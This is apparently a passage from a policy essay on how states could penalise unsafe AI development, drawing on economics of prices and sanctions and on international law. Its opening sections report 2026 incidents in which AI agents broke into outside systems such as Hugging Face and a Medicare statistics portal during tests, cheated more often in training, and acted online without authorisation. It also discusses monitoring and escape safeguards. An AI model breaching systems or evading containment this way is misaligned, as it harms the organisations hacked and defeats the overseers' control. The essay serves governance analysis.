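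An assessor with only a checklist would probably have seen nothing wrong, since OpenAI ran its tests in an isolated environment. An assessor who could read internal alerts or speak to staff in private might have learned a lot. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes how two employees told executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, which is race pressure inside a company. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. The cheating would have been harder to spot, since OpenAI discovered that it had become more frequent during a training run in a later review, using monitors it had improved after the break-in.

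Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the incident a foreseeable failure of governance. The weak monitoring seems foreseeable, but the break-in itself less so. A large laboratory receives many alerts, and the staff who let the test continue in June knew more about it than a visiting inspector would have. The inspector could have reported that nobody was reliably connecting the warnings, even without being able to predict the break-in.

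In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributes the cases it disclosed on July 30 to a more mundane cause, a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left test machines connected to the internet when both companies believed they were not. Its models then gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July, when it reviewed old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observes that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

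Documents would have misled an assessor here because they would have recorded the shared mistake, but anyone who tried the connection would have found it open. Anthropic lists checking internet access before the tests and monitoring the test records live among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. An assessor could have noticed that both were missing.

The models' behavior was harder to foresee. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but acknowledged in a later assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An assessor who relied on those audits would also have been falsely reassured.

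In the third case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 19 and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI noticed the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier runs. It had documented the breach internally by August 12 and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the breach.

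At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company should have told those affected much sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. It had since alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. An assessor could have asked in the spring whether OpenAI had such an alarm, but could not have reported the breach itself in June or July, because OpenAI did not know about it.

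In all three cases, an inspector could have asked who was watching the tests as they ran and who had last checked that the test environment was closed, and honest answers would have been worrying. A foreign government relying on published frameworks would not have learned those answers, although it could easily have seen that American rules left most choices about monitoring and checking tests to the companies.

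Three failures cannot show that weak monitoring predicts incidents, because other laboratories with equally weak monitoring may have had none. To test this, assessors would have to grade many laboratories in advance and see whether those with poor grades had more incidents. Near misses are frequent enough to make this possible. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving misaligned agents.

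Counting incidents still leaves a wide margin of error. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, and in six of them, about one in 23,500, a model gained access to real organizations. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so it is safer to count three separate incidents. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it. An assessor would also have to guess how often such a break-in would grow into a crossing.

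### Objections to scoring safety practices

Governments may require the precautions inspectors can see and neglect the rest. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem by considering workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. For example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may give up on teaching curiosity and creative thinking.

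A large penalty for unsafe practices would give laboratories a strong incentive to improve whatever assessors measure. If assessors counted test reports, laboratories would produce more of them and might neglect other precautions. Surprise inspections would reduce this problem. If a laboratory has neglected 20 of its 100 safeguards, an inspector who checks 10 chosen at random on arrival will find at least one neglected safeguard about nine times out of ten.

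Surprise doesn't help with precautions that nobody can measure. For these, Holmström and Milgrom's result is a reason to keep the penalty for unsafe practices moderate and to retain some penalty for harm. But a moderate penalty would offset less of the race pressure, so the objection still has some force.

A penalty for unsafe practices could lead laboratories to hide near misses, just as a crossing penalty could lead them to hide small escapes. A laboratory that considers only penalties will report an incident if the penalty for reporting it is smaller than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of being caught. If outsiders discover 1 hidden incident in 20, the penalty for hiding one must be more than 20 times the penalty for reporting it. The real chance of discovery may be low, since Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

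American aviation dealt with the same problem in the 1970s. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects reports of near misses from pilots and others and removes the reporters' names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. Participants in the workshop on risk modeling suggested a similar independent channel for AI, with legal protection for developers who report in good faith.

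A practice penalty would count a near miss against a state only if the state hid it. Inspectors could still mark the state down for weak monitoring they found themselves. Reporters would be less protected than in aviation, because there are so few leading AI laboratories that removing a name from a report would seldom hide who sent it. Disclosure also carries legal risk at present. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. But disclosure does help others. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began the review that found its own cases.

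Governments will also object that inspection exposes secrets. An inspector who reads monitoring records may see training methods, or security weaknesses that a rival's spies could use. The workshop's participants favored tiered disclosure, in which many people receive the general findings and only trusted technical bodies see the details. Foreign governments might need to know only the grade. They would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence they could not see, and would trust them less if the developer chose what the inspectors examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June fell outside those dates.

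Inspecting a laboratory's safety practices may reveal less about its work than inspecting its AI capabilities. For example, an inspector can confirm that an alarm works by setting it off, without learning how the laboratory trains its models.

Assessors may also be partisan, since a rival has reason to grade a state harshly and an ally has reason to grade it leniently. The workshop's participants looked at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models into one assessment. Its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and according to the workshop paper, its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming compared with the higher projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to want low estimates of their own risk. The paper's suggestions include assigning evaluators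 to developers at random and forbidding an organization to audit a developer that it also advises. Governments could also appoint separate panels and impose a penalty only where the panels agreed on a grade, although an ally's panel could then block every penalty.

### What a tenfold error does to the penalty

The earlier example assumed that a crossing would do $10 trillion of harm and that the yearly chance of one was 1 percent for a careless state and 0.1 percent for a careful one. The table shows how errors in the assessors' estimates would change a penalty of *p* × *H*.

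| Assessors' error | Careless state pays | Careful state pays | Saved by taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| Ten times too low for both | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Ten times too high for both | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| Ten times too low for the careless state only | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Ten times too high for the careful state only | $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |

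If assessors underestimate the chance of a crossing for both states, a government would refuse to spend $20 billion on precautions that would prevent $90 billion of expected harm. If they overestimate it for both, a government might spend hundreds of billions to prevent the same harm, and the careless state's penalty for a single year would equal the largest total penalty that the earlier example assumed other states could impose. Errors that affect only one state are the most damaging, because they remove the reason to take care. Two smaller errors can also remove it, since both states appear to run the same risk if assessors rate the careless one about three times too low and the careful one about three times too high.

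Setting a penalty based on what a state gains from carelessness requires a much less precise estimate of *p*. In the two-state race described earlier, a year of carelessness was worth $500 billion to a government and added $18 billion to its own expected losses from a crossing, so the penalty for carelessness had to exceed the penalty for care by $482 billion. If the government believed that every crossing probability was ten times higher, its added losses would be $180 billion and the necessary difference would fall to $320 billion. If it believed that the probabilities were ten times lower, the difference would be about $498 billion. A hundredfold range in *p* therefore changes the necessary difference by little more than half.

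Assessors would still need a rough value of *p* to decide whether the practices deserve any penalty. If the risk were a tenth of the assumed value, a year of carelessness would do only $9 billion of expected harm to others, and other governments would struggle to justify a threat of $498 billion to prevent it.

If governments base the penalty on a grade, they risk grading a state wrongly. Suppose assessors grade a careful state as careless, or a careless one as careful, one time in ten. Taking care then raises a state's chance of a good grade from 10 percent to 90 percent, so the penalty for a bad grade has to exceed the penalty for a good one by $482 billion ÷ 0.8, or about $600 billion, to deter as strongly as before. A careful state would pay that extra penalty one year in ten. If the assessors were wrong one time in four, the difference would have to be nearly $1 trillion. Assessors would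 make fewer errors if they graded practices they can hardly disagree about, such as whether anyone watches a test while it runs.

### Who assesses AI developers now

Outside assessment still depends heavily on AI companies inviting it. In its July report, Anthropic promised to talk with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. Companies can withdraw such promises, and no foreign government has a right to the evaluators' findings.

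Governments also test models themselves, and these tests can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access during its tests, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Inspectors who run dangerous tests would need the same containment and monitoring that they demand from others.

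American states have begun to require safety disclosures. According to the workshop paper on risk modeling, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess whether their systems could contribute to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the assessments and their protections. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These laws give outside assessors some information, but it comes from the developers themselves.

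The European Union's AI Act goes further by empowering the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. These powers could produce good evidence about models on the European market. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the break-in. Developers may run their most dangerous tests on systems they never intend to sell.

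The Commission's powers and the American laws apply to companies. International bodies already grade states on how well they supervise banks and airlines, but none of the arrangements described here grades a state on its AI practices. The closest is the survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues, which maps their rules but does not assess how much risk remains.

Assessors should grade a state mainly on its worst laboratory and on whether its inspectorate would find that laboratory and stop it. Averaging the laboratories would understate the risk. Suppose a state has five, four with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a crossing and one with a 1 percent chance. The average is 0.28 percent, but the yearly chance that at least one of them has a crossing is about 1.4 percent, and the worst laboratory accounts for most of it.

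## A price on risk or a ban on certain practices

Governments could penalize unsafe AI practices in two ways. They could charge a state more as its AI development becomes riskier and let it continue if it pays, or they could ban certain practices and set a penalty meant to stop them. The penalty could be $90 billion a year under either scheme, but a state that paid it would be complying with the first and violating the second.

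The legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984) drew this distinction for law in general in *Prices and Sanctions*. According to a summary in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 column of reviews, he defines a price as money owed for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. Under a price on risk, a state that took slightly more risk would pay slightly more, but under a ban, a state that just crossed the line into forbidden conduct would face the whole penalty.

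Cooter concludes that people respond to changes in the level of a price, but that when there is a sanction, they respond mostly to where the line is drawn. A typical sanction is far larger than it needs to be to deter most people, so moderately raising or lowering it changes little. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching page based on his article, adds that most people will obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable penalty. Governments in an AI race are different, because a $90 billion penalty for crossing the line would be far less than what they hope to gain by crossing it.

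Cooter also proposes that officials use a sanction if they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price if they can measure the harm but don't know the right behavior. Assessors of AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the harm to expect from a particular laboratory. They know much more about how laboratories should behave in some situations, such as that somebody should watch a dangerous test while it runs. In those situations, Cooter's rule favors banning the unsafe practice. The rule is less helpful for questions like how fast a laboratory should go, where outsiders know neither the harm nor the right answer.

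Some penalties are hard to classify as prices or sanctions. Cooter treats strict liability (paying for any harm one causes) as a price and negligence liability (paying only if one was careless) as a sanction. By that test, a penalty on every state with a crossing would be a price on crossings, although the governments imposing it would probably call it a punishment.

### When a fixed limit beats a price

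*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, asks whether a regulator should control an activity by setting a price or by ordering a fixed amount. If the regulator has full knowledge, the choice makes no difference, because there is normally a price that produces whatever amount it wants. If it doesn't know what compliance costs, a price leaves the amount uncertain and an order leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come.

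His main result measures how much better a price does than a fixed limit, on average. Applied to safeguards against a crossing, let *c* be how fast the cost of each further safeguard rises, *b* how fast its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about cost. The advantage of the price is then

σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²).

A price does better if *c* is larger than *b*, and a limit does better if *b* is larger.

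Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state can adopt up to ten safeguards and outsiders think six is right. At six, they expect one more safeguard to cost $50 billion and bring $50 billion of benefit. Each further safeguard costs $10 billion more than the last, and outsiders may be wrong about the cost by $20 billion in either direction. If they charge $50 billion for each missing safeguard and the true cost is $20 billion higher than they thought, the state will keep only four. Whether that matters depends on *b*:

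- If the benefit changes by only $2 billion per safeguard, dropping two loses $104 billion of protection and saves $120 billion. The price does $16 billion better than a limit of six.
- If the benefit changes by $20 billion per safeguard, dropping two loses $140 billion of protection to save the same $120 billion. The price does $20 billion worse.

The results are the same if the true cost is $20 billion lower and the state adopts eight.

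Weitzman's formula doesn't include uncertainty about benefits, so doubt about how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself favor a price or a ban. The exception is when the costs and benefits of caution rise and fall together. A price then works badly, because the state cuts its precautions just when others need them most. AI may well be such a case, because a government gives up most by being careful when its systems are about to become very powerful, which is also when an escape could do the most harm.

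Whether the harm rises steeply depends on what the regulator is controlling. The practice penalty *p* × *H* treats expected harm as proportional to the crossing probability, so *b* is zero and Weitzman's rule favors a price. But nobody can measure the crossing probability directly, and governments control it only through practices. Suppose a system tries to escape once a year and three independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten. If a crossing would do $10 trillion of harm to others, as in the earlier example, the expected harm is as follows.

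| Safeguards missing | Yearly chance of a crossing | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 percent | $10 billion |
| One | 1 percent | $100 billion |
| Two | 10 percent | $1 trillion |
| Three | 100 percent | $10 trillion |

A charge of $90 billion per missing safeguard would be right for the first, but only a tenth of the right amount for the second and a hundredth for the third. Outsiders could instead raise the charge with each missing safeguard, following the table. Weitzman accepts that a full schedule of charges like this would in principle beat both a single price and a single limit, but considers it too complicated to draw up and keep current. In AI, it would also require probabilities that assessors cannot yet supply.

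Costs support the same conclusion. When the cost of each extra unit hardly rises, a small mistake in setting the price leads to far too much or far too little of the activity. In the race described earlier, each percentage point added to a state's chance of winning was worth the same $50 billion. A $90 billion penalty would therefore work if the gain were just below the break-even point of about 2.2 points and fail if it were just above, and outsiders could not estimate the gain that closely.

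Weitzman thought that prices could go disastrously wrong far more often than limits. Their main advantage, which he also identified, is that when many independent producers supply the same thing, a price leads the cheapest ones to produce most of it. This advantage matters little for an agreement among a handful of AI powers, but it could matter more inside a country with many developers. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) finds that for pollution, each jurisdiction can apply the original test to its own costs and benefits if the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent.

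His 1974 article also notes, outside the formula, that measuring how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine into nearby streams is difficult or impossible, but checking whether the mine has installed a particular anti-pollution technology is fairly easy. A rule requiring the technology is therefore easier to enforce than a price on the pollution. Inspectors of AI laboratories are in the same position, because they can check a laboratory's practices more easily than they can measure the risk it creates.

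### The day-care fine

A sanction can also become a price without anyone intending it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field study of how many parents collected their children late at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a comparison, with no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

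| Average late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness roughly doubled at day-care centers that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after the fine ended. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) was a follow-up with the same fine. Lateness rose again, and it rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often beforehand increased their lateness the most.

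Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine suggested to parents that nothing worse would happen if they were often late. Before the fine, they didn't know what the center would do, and it might have expelled the child. Parents seem to have tested this gradually, since lateness rose over three or four weeks before leveling off. The second is that the fine changed which social norm applied. Parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's generosity, but they had no such hesitation about a service they were paying for.

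This result doesn't always hold. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would stop lateness, and theirs was less than a babysitter's hourly pay. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that in 2013 began charging late parents 1 to 10 euros per quarter-hour, depending on income. The town also warned that it could exclude the children of persistent latecomers. Late arrivals fell 40 percent, from about 159 a month to 96.

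The French evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests. The study had no comparison group, and Deschamps and Pénin had full records for 2012 from only 11 of the 32 centers, so they used those to estimate the rest. At those 11, lateness fell by 42 percent overall between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, but it rose at three. Several features of the scheme could explain the fall, including the threat of exclusion, the larger charges for longer delays, and the year that parents and staff spent designing it. Deschamps and Pénin point out that the town never said exactly when it would exclude a child, so parents still had to fear a penalty worse than the charge.

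The explanation about information seems to apply to governments. Suppose a state has avoided the riskiest experiments because it doesn't know how others would react. If a coalition then announces a modest penalty, the state may conclude that the coalition won't do more. It could test this by worsening its practices a little at a time, as the parents did. A moderate penalty is easier to believe than a ruinous one, but it can also reveal that the coalition has nothing stronger.

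The explanation about norms is less certain to apply to governments, which don't feel guilt as parents do. But officials and engineers do, and a government may be careful partly because recklessness would be shameful at home and abroad. There is some evidence about organizations in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2008), a study of long-term care institutions in Norway that left patients waiting in hospital beds. Delays fell when institutions moved from a hospital that fined them for delays to one that did not, and rose when they moved the other way. Holmås and colleagues attribute this to fines weakening the institutions' own motivation to help. Care institutions don't face race pressure, so the comparison with rival powers is loose.

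To avoid the day-care result, a coalition could hold a stronger measure in reserve and leave some doubt about when it would use that measure. It could also call the payment a penalty and keep demanding that the practices stop.

### Buying the right to gamble

The more basic objection to a charge on risk is moral. An AI red line applies whatever the benefit of breaking it, but a state facing a price can weigh the benefit against the cost. A rich state could pay the charge every year and continue to put everyone's safety at risk. For the same risk, a $90 billion charge would be affordable for the United States, at about 0.3 percent of annual output, but ruinous for a country with an output of $1 trillion, at 9 percent.

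Setting the charge equal to the expected harm does not answer this. If a careless state paid $100 billion a year to the people it endangered, each of the world's 8 billion people would receive about $12. None of them would have agreed to the bargain. Most sanctions between states also pay victims nothing.

Migotti (2024) argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties are not prices, and that the two are not equivalent in practice just because both attach costs to actions. In the case of AI, a state that has paid a price can say it owes nothing more, whereas a state under sanctions still has to change its practices.

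A defender of the charge can reply that some risk is unavoidable. In the invented example, even careful development carries a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a crossing, so banning all risk would mean banning advanced AI. Anyone who rejects that ban already accepts some risk, and charging for it is better than allowing it for free. The red line still forbids the crossing itself. This reply works for small risks, but it doesn't explain why a state should be able to pay to take as much risk as it likes.

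Charging richer states more, as Asnières charged richer parents, would remove the advantage of wealth but still let states pay to take the risk. The penalty could also grow with repetition, for example by starting at $90 billion a year and doubling each year that the practices continue. In the race described earlier, where carelessness was worth $482 billion a year, the penalty would first exceed the gain in the fourth year, at $720 billion. A calculating government would be careless for three years and then reform, having run about a 3 percent chance of a crossing. If it expected to win the race by then, it might never reform. The fourth penalty would also bring the total to $1.35 trillion, more than the $1 trillion that the earlier example took as the most other states could impose. Escalation therefore suits slow problems, such as a government that keeps postponing an inspectorate, better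 than a short race.

States could limit risk more directly by agreeing that nobody may run more than, say, a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a crossing, whatever they are willing to pay. Below that cap, a state would pay $10 billion for each tenth of a percentage point of risk, so it would still have a reason to lower it, which a ban alone would not provide. If a state exceeded the cap, the coalition would stop charging it and instead restrict its chips and research until it had lost the lead it gained.

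Race pressure would probably push every leading state up to the cap. Using the earlier numbers, each extra tenth of a point of risk is worth about $54 billion to a state in the race, far more than the $10 billion charge. Two states at a 0.5 percent cap would together produce about a 1 percent yearly chance of a crossing. Negotiators should therefore choose the cap as if everyone will reach it, and treat the charge as a minor incentive.

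They would also have to decide whether a careful state could sell its unused allowance to a careless one. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Risks from two laboratories are poor substitutes if one has much more dangerous systems. Trading would also revive the objection about buying the right to gamble, since the richest state could buy everyone else's allowance.

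### Putting the line where people can see it

A risk cap expressed as a probability has a serious weakness, because assessors could easily judge a careful state to be over the cap and a careless one under it. The careless state would dispute every estimate, and its allies would have an excuse not to act.

Once outsiders discover a crossing, they can usually agree that it happened, but carelessness comes in degrees, and a state can increase it in small steps. Suppose a government relaxes its rules once a year for ten years, and each change raises the yearly probability of a crossing by a quarter. The first change raises it from 0.1 to 0.125 percent and adds $2.5 billion of expected harm to other states, which hardly seems enough to justify a diplomatic dispute. After the tenth change, the probability is about 0.93 percent, close to that of the careless state, although no single change was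 dramatic.

A rule can depend on whether a specific event happened instead of on the sliding scale. For example, it could ban training an AI system with more than a stated amount of computation without outside review. Several draft treaties contain limits on computation. Whether the review took place is a yes-or-no question, and a very large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity.

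This visibility makes the penalty easier to enforce. Suppose a coalition would punish a plain breach of the rule nine times in ten, but a disputed finding of carelessness only three times in ten. To offset the $482 billion gain from a year of carelessness, the penalty would have to be about $540 billion for a plain breach and about $1.6 trillion for a disputed finding. The second figure is well over what other states could impose. A clear rule therefore makes deterrence possible, but it still requires a very large penalty.

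The rule loses accuracy because scale is only a rough sign of danger. A huge system for forecasting the weather would need a review, while a smaller one trained specifically for hacking would not. Methods also improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year to build an equally capable system, after three years they would need only an eighth as much, and a limit that once caught the most dangerous systems would miss them. Cooter's account of sanctions suggests that developers would pay close attention to exactly where the limit is. They might train just below it, or split one large run into several smaller ones.

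Someone would have to keep updating the limit. Weitzman notes that an agency can adjust prices more flexibly than a legislature can adjust quantities, but that it may also give in more easily to special interests. Similarly, a technical panel could lower the limit every year, but AI companies would lobby it each time. A limit written into a treaty would be harder to weaken, but might soon be useless.

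A limit on training scale would also have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, when agents broke into outside systems during tests and other runs. Those failures call for other rules, such as a ban on testing a system's hacking skills unless an outsider has just confirmed that the test machine can't reach the internet. This ban is as easy to check as the limit on scale and targets the danger much more directly. But it covers only a known kind of failure, and the next one may be different.

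Clear rules and expert judgment can be applied in sequence. The scale of a training run determines whether a review is required, and the reviewers then assess the laboratory's practices in detail and in private. If they refuse permission and the developer goes ahead, that is also visible, and other states can punish it without publishing the reviewers' evidence or agreeing on a probability.

Standards could still erode gradually under the review if each year's reviewers approved practices slightly worse than the previous year's. If the risk rose by a quarter each year, it would be more than nine times as high after ten years. Reviewers would see the full increase only if they compared the state with the year the agreement began, rather than with the previous year.

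## International rules that already judge a state's care

A state that skips a required safety review has broken a rule even if its AI systems never escape. International lawyers call such a rule an obligation of conduct, a legal duty to take due care. A state breaks an obligation of result only if it fails to bring about or avoid a particular outcome. A practice penalty would enforce an obligation of conduct, while a crossing penalty would enforce an obligation of result. International courts have developed many obligations of conduct but seldom penalize states for breaking them. The bodies that do penalize states for poor practice, in banking, aviation and nuclear energy, mostly work outside the courts.

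### When a state breaks a duty to prevent something

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), articles by the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty. Tams (2002) points out that the UN General Assembly only took note of them, although courts rely on them heavily.

Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that these are usually duties of best efforts, so a state must take all reasonable or necessary measures but doesn't guarantee that they will work. A breach therefore requires both a lack of care and the event. A draft that the Commission discussed in 1978 was more explicit, allowing no breach unless the event followed from a lack of prevention.

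State A is careless but has no crossing, while State B is careful but has one. The table shows which of them would break a treaty on AI crossings, depending on how negotiators worded the duty.

| Duty in the treaty | State A: careless, no crossing | State B: careful, one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing may happen | No breach | Breach |
| Use best efforts to prevent a crossing | No breach yet | No breach |
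| Take certain precautions, such as outside review | Breach | No breach |

Under the second wording, A could run ten times B's risk for decades without breaking the rule. Negotiators who wanted to penalize carelessness might still choose that wording because it sounds like a demand for care. In practice it would work like the negligence rule, under which other states punish a crossing only if they find that the state was careless, and punishment would come too late for the worst crossings.

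The leading case on this rule is *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. According to the Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, the judges found no evidence that Serbia had carried out the killings or been complicit in them. They described the duty to prevent genocide as a duty of conduct, which required Serbia to take all measures reasonably available. How much a state must do depends partly on its influence over the people likely to commit the crime, and Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serbs.

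The judges then cited Article 14(3) and held that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place. The duty to act begins earlier, when the state learns of a serious risk or should have learned of it. A government that ignored such a risk would have neglected its duty, but it would not be legally responsible if no genocide followed.

Serbia paid no compensation, because the judges could not establish that the massacre would not have happened if Serbia had tried to stop it. The same question would arise after an AI crossing. The careless state could argue that its system would have escaped even with proper care, and investigators might be unable to refute this if nobody had seen that kind of failure before.

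### Duties that a state can break before any harm

Preparing to do something unlawful is not usually unlawful in itself. The commentary on the 2001 articles gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which spent about a year building works on its own territory to divert the Danube. The International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia broke its treaty with Hungary only when it diverted the water, because it could have abandoned the plan until then. By the same reasoning, a government that let a laboratory build a system likely to escape would not yet have broken a rule against escapes.

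A treaty can avoid this problem by requiring the precaution itself. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river between them. A treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before approving the mills. The Court found that Uruguay had broken this duty, even though Argentina did not prove that the mill in operation had polluted the river or that Uruguay had been careless about pollution. The Court also held that general international law requires a state to assess the environmental impact of a project that may do significant harm across a border, and that due care includes supervising private companies as well as passing rules for them.

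Costa Rica lost on that point in 2015. It had built a road along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, without first assessing the impact. Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm, but the Court still found that Costa Rica should have done the assessment. In both this case and Uruguay's, the only remedy for the omitted step was a public declaration that the state had broken the law, and the mill and the road stayed in place.

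The International Law Commission completed a second set of articles in 2001, on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities. They cover lawful but risky activities, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe advanced AI. Under the articles, a state must require permission before such an activity begins, assess the risk, notify the states it could affect and consult them on reducing it. The greater the danger, the more care the state owes. These duties resemble the safety practices that a penalty for unsafe development would enforce. But the articles apply only to harm through physical consequences, so they might cover an AI system that shut down a power grid but not one that only copied itself to foreign servers. They also provide for no penalty, and governments have never turned them into a treaty.

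The Court went further in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly. It held that states have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that they must meet a stringent standard of care because the harm is so serious. Whether an activity creates a risk of significant harm depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The formula *p* × *H* uses the same two quantities, but the Court didn't say to multiply them.

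The opinion also holds that a government can break its duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though those emissions are not its own acts. A government that fails to regulate AI laboratories would be in a similar position. But advisory opinions don't bind states. Climate change is also already doing harm, so the opinion leaves open what happens when a government neglects a danger that has not yet caused any.

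Lawyers have begun to extend these duties to AI. According to an article in the online journal Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory, and to try to prevent harm abroad from malfunction as well as misuse. The Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the laws of war. *Military AI and Common Article 1* (Opinio Juris, 2026) interprets this duty as requiring all reasonable measures against foreseeable violations throughout the life of a military AI system, starting with its design. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* considers how a state could be responsible even before deployment, if it failed to make sure that a system complied with the law when developing or buying it.

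A duty of care on the state would also make it less important to resolve who is legally responsible for an autonomous system's acts. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2024) describes the legal scholar Jaemin Lee's view that highly autonomous systems may be so far beyond human control that it is problematic to hold owners responsible for acts they neither knew of nor controlled. The article argues that existing law can still attribute those acts to a state, directly or indirectly. Under a duty of care, a government that never required containment would have failed by its own omission, so other states would not have to settle who legally performed the system's acts.

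How existing law applies to AI is still mostly a question for scholars. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (September 2026), Koh and Walton respond to warnings from AI executives by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Harold Koh had earlier helped found the Oxford Process, a group that issued statements, each signed by more than 100 leading lawyers, on how existing law covers cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. The group formed because official negotiations had stalled, and it also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Statements like these can clarify what care a state owes, but they don't oblige any government to act against a state that neglects it.

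### Countermeasures, retorsion and a risk that has injured nobody

Even a binding ruling may change little. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, the columnist Browne (2026) recalls that judges in The Hague unanimously struck down China's expansive claims in the South China Sea, after which China's foreign ministry called the verdict "nothing but a scrap of paper" and China increased its pressure on its neighbors. Browne expects similar limits on any AI agreement between China and the United States. Other states would therefore have to impose any real penalty themselves, and they have two main ways to do so under international law.

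A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's own obligations, but which the law permits because it answers another state's breach. Refusing to honor a trade agreement is an example. The International Law Commission sets strict conditions for countermeasures, and they fit badly when a careless state has not yet harmed anyone:

- The other state must already have broken the law. A government that takes countermeasures and turns out to be wrong about this becomes a lawbreaker itself.
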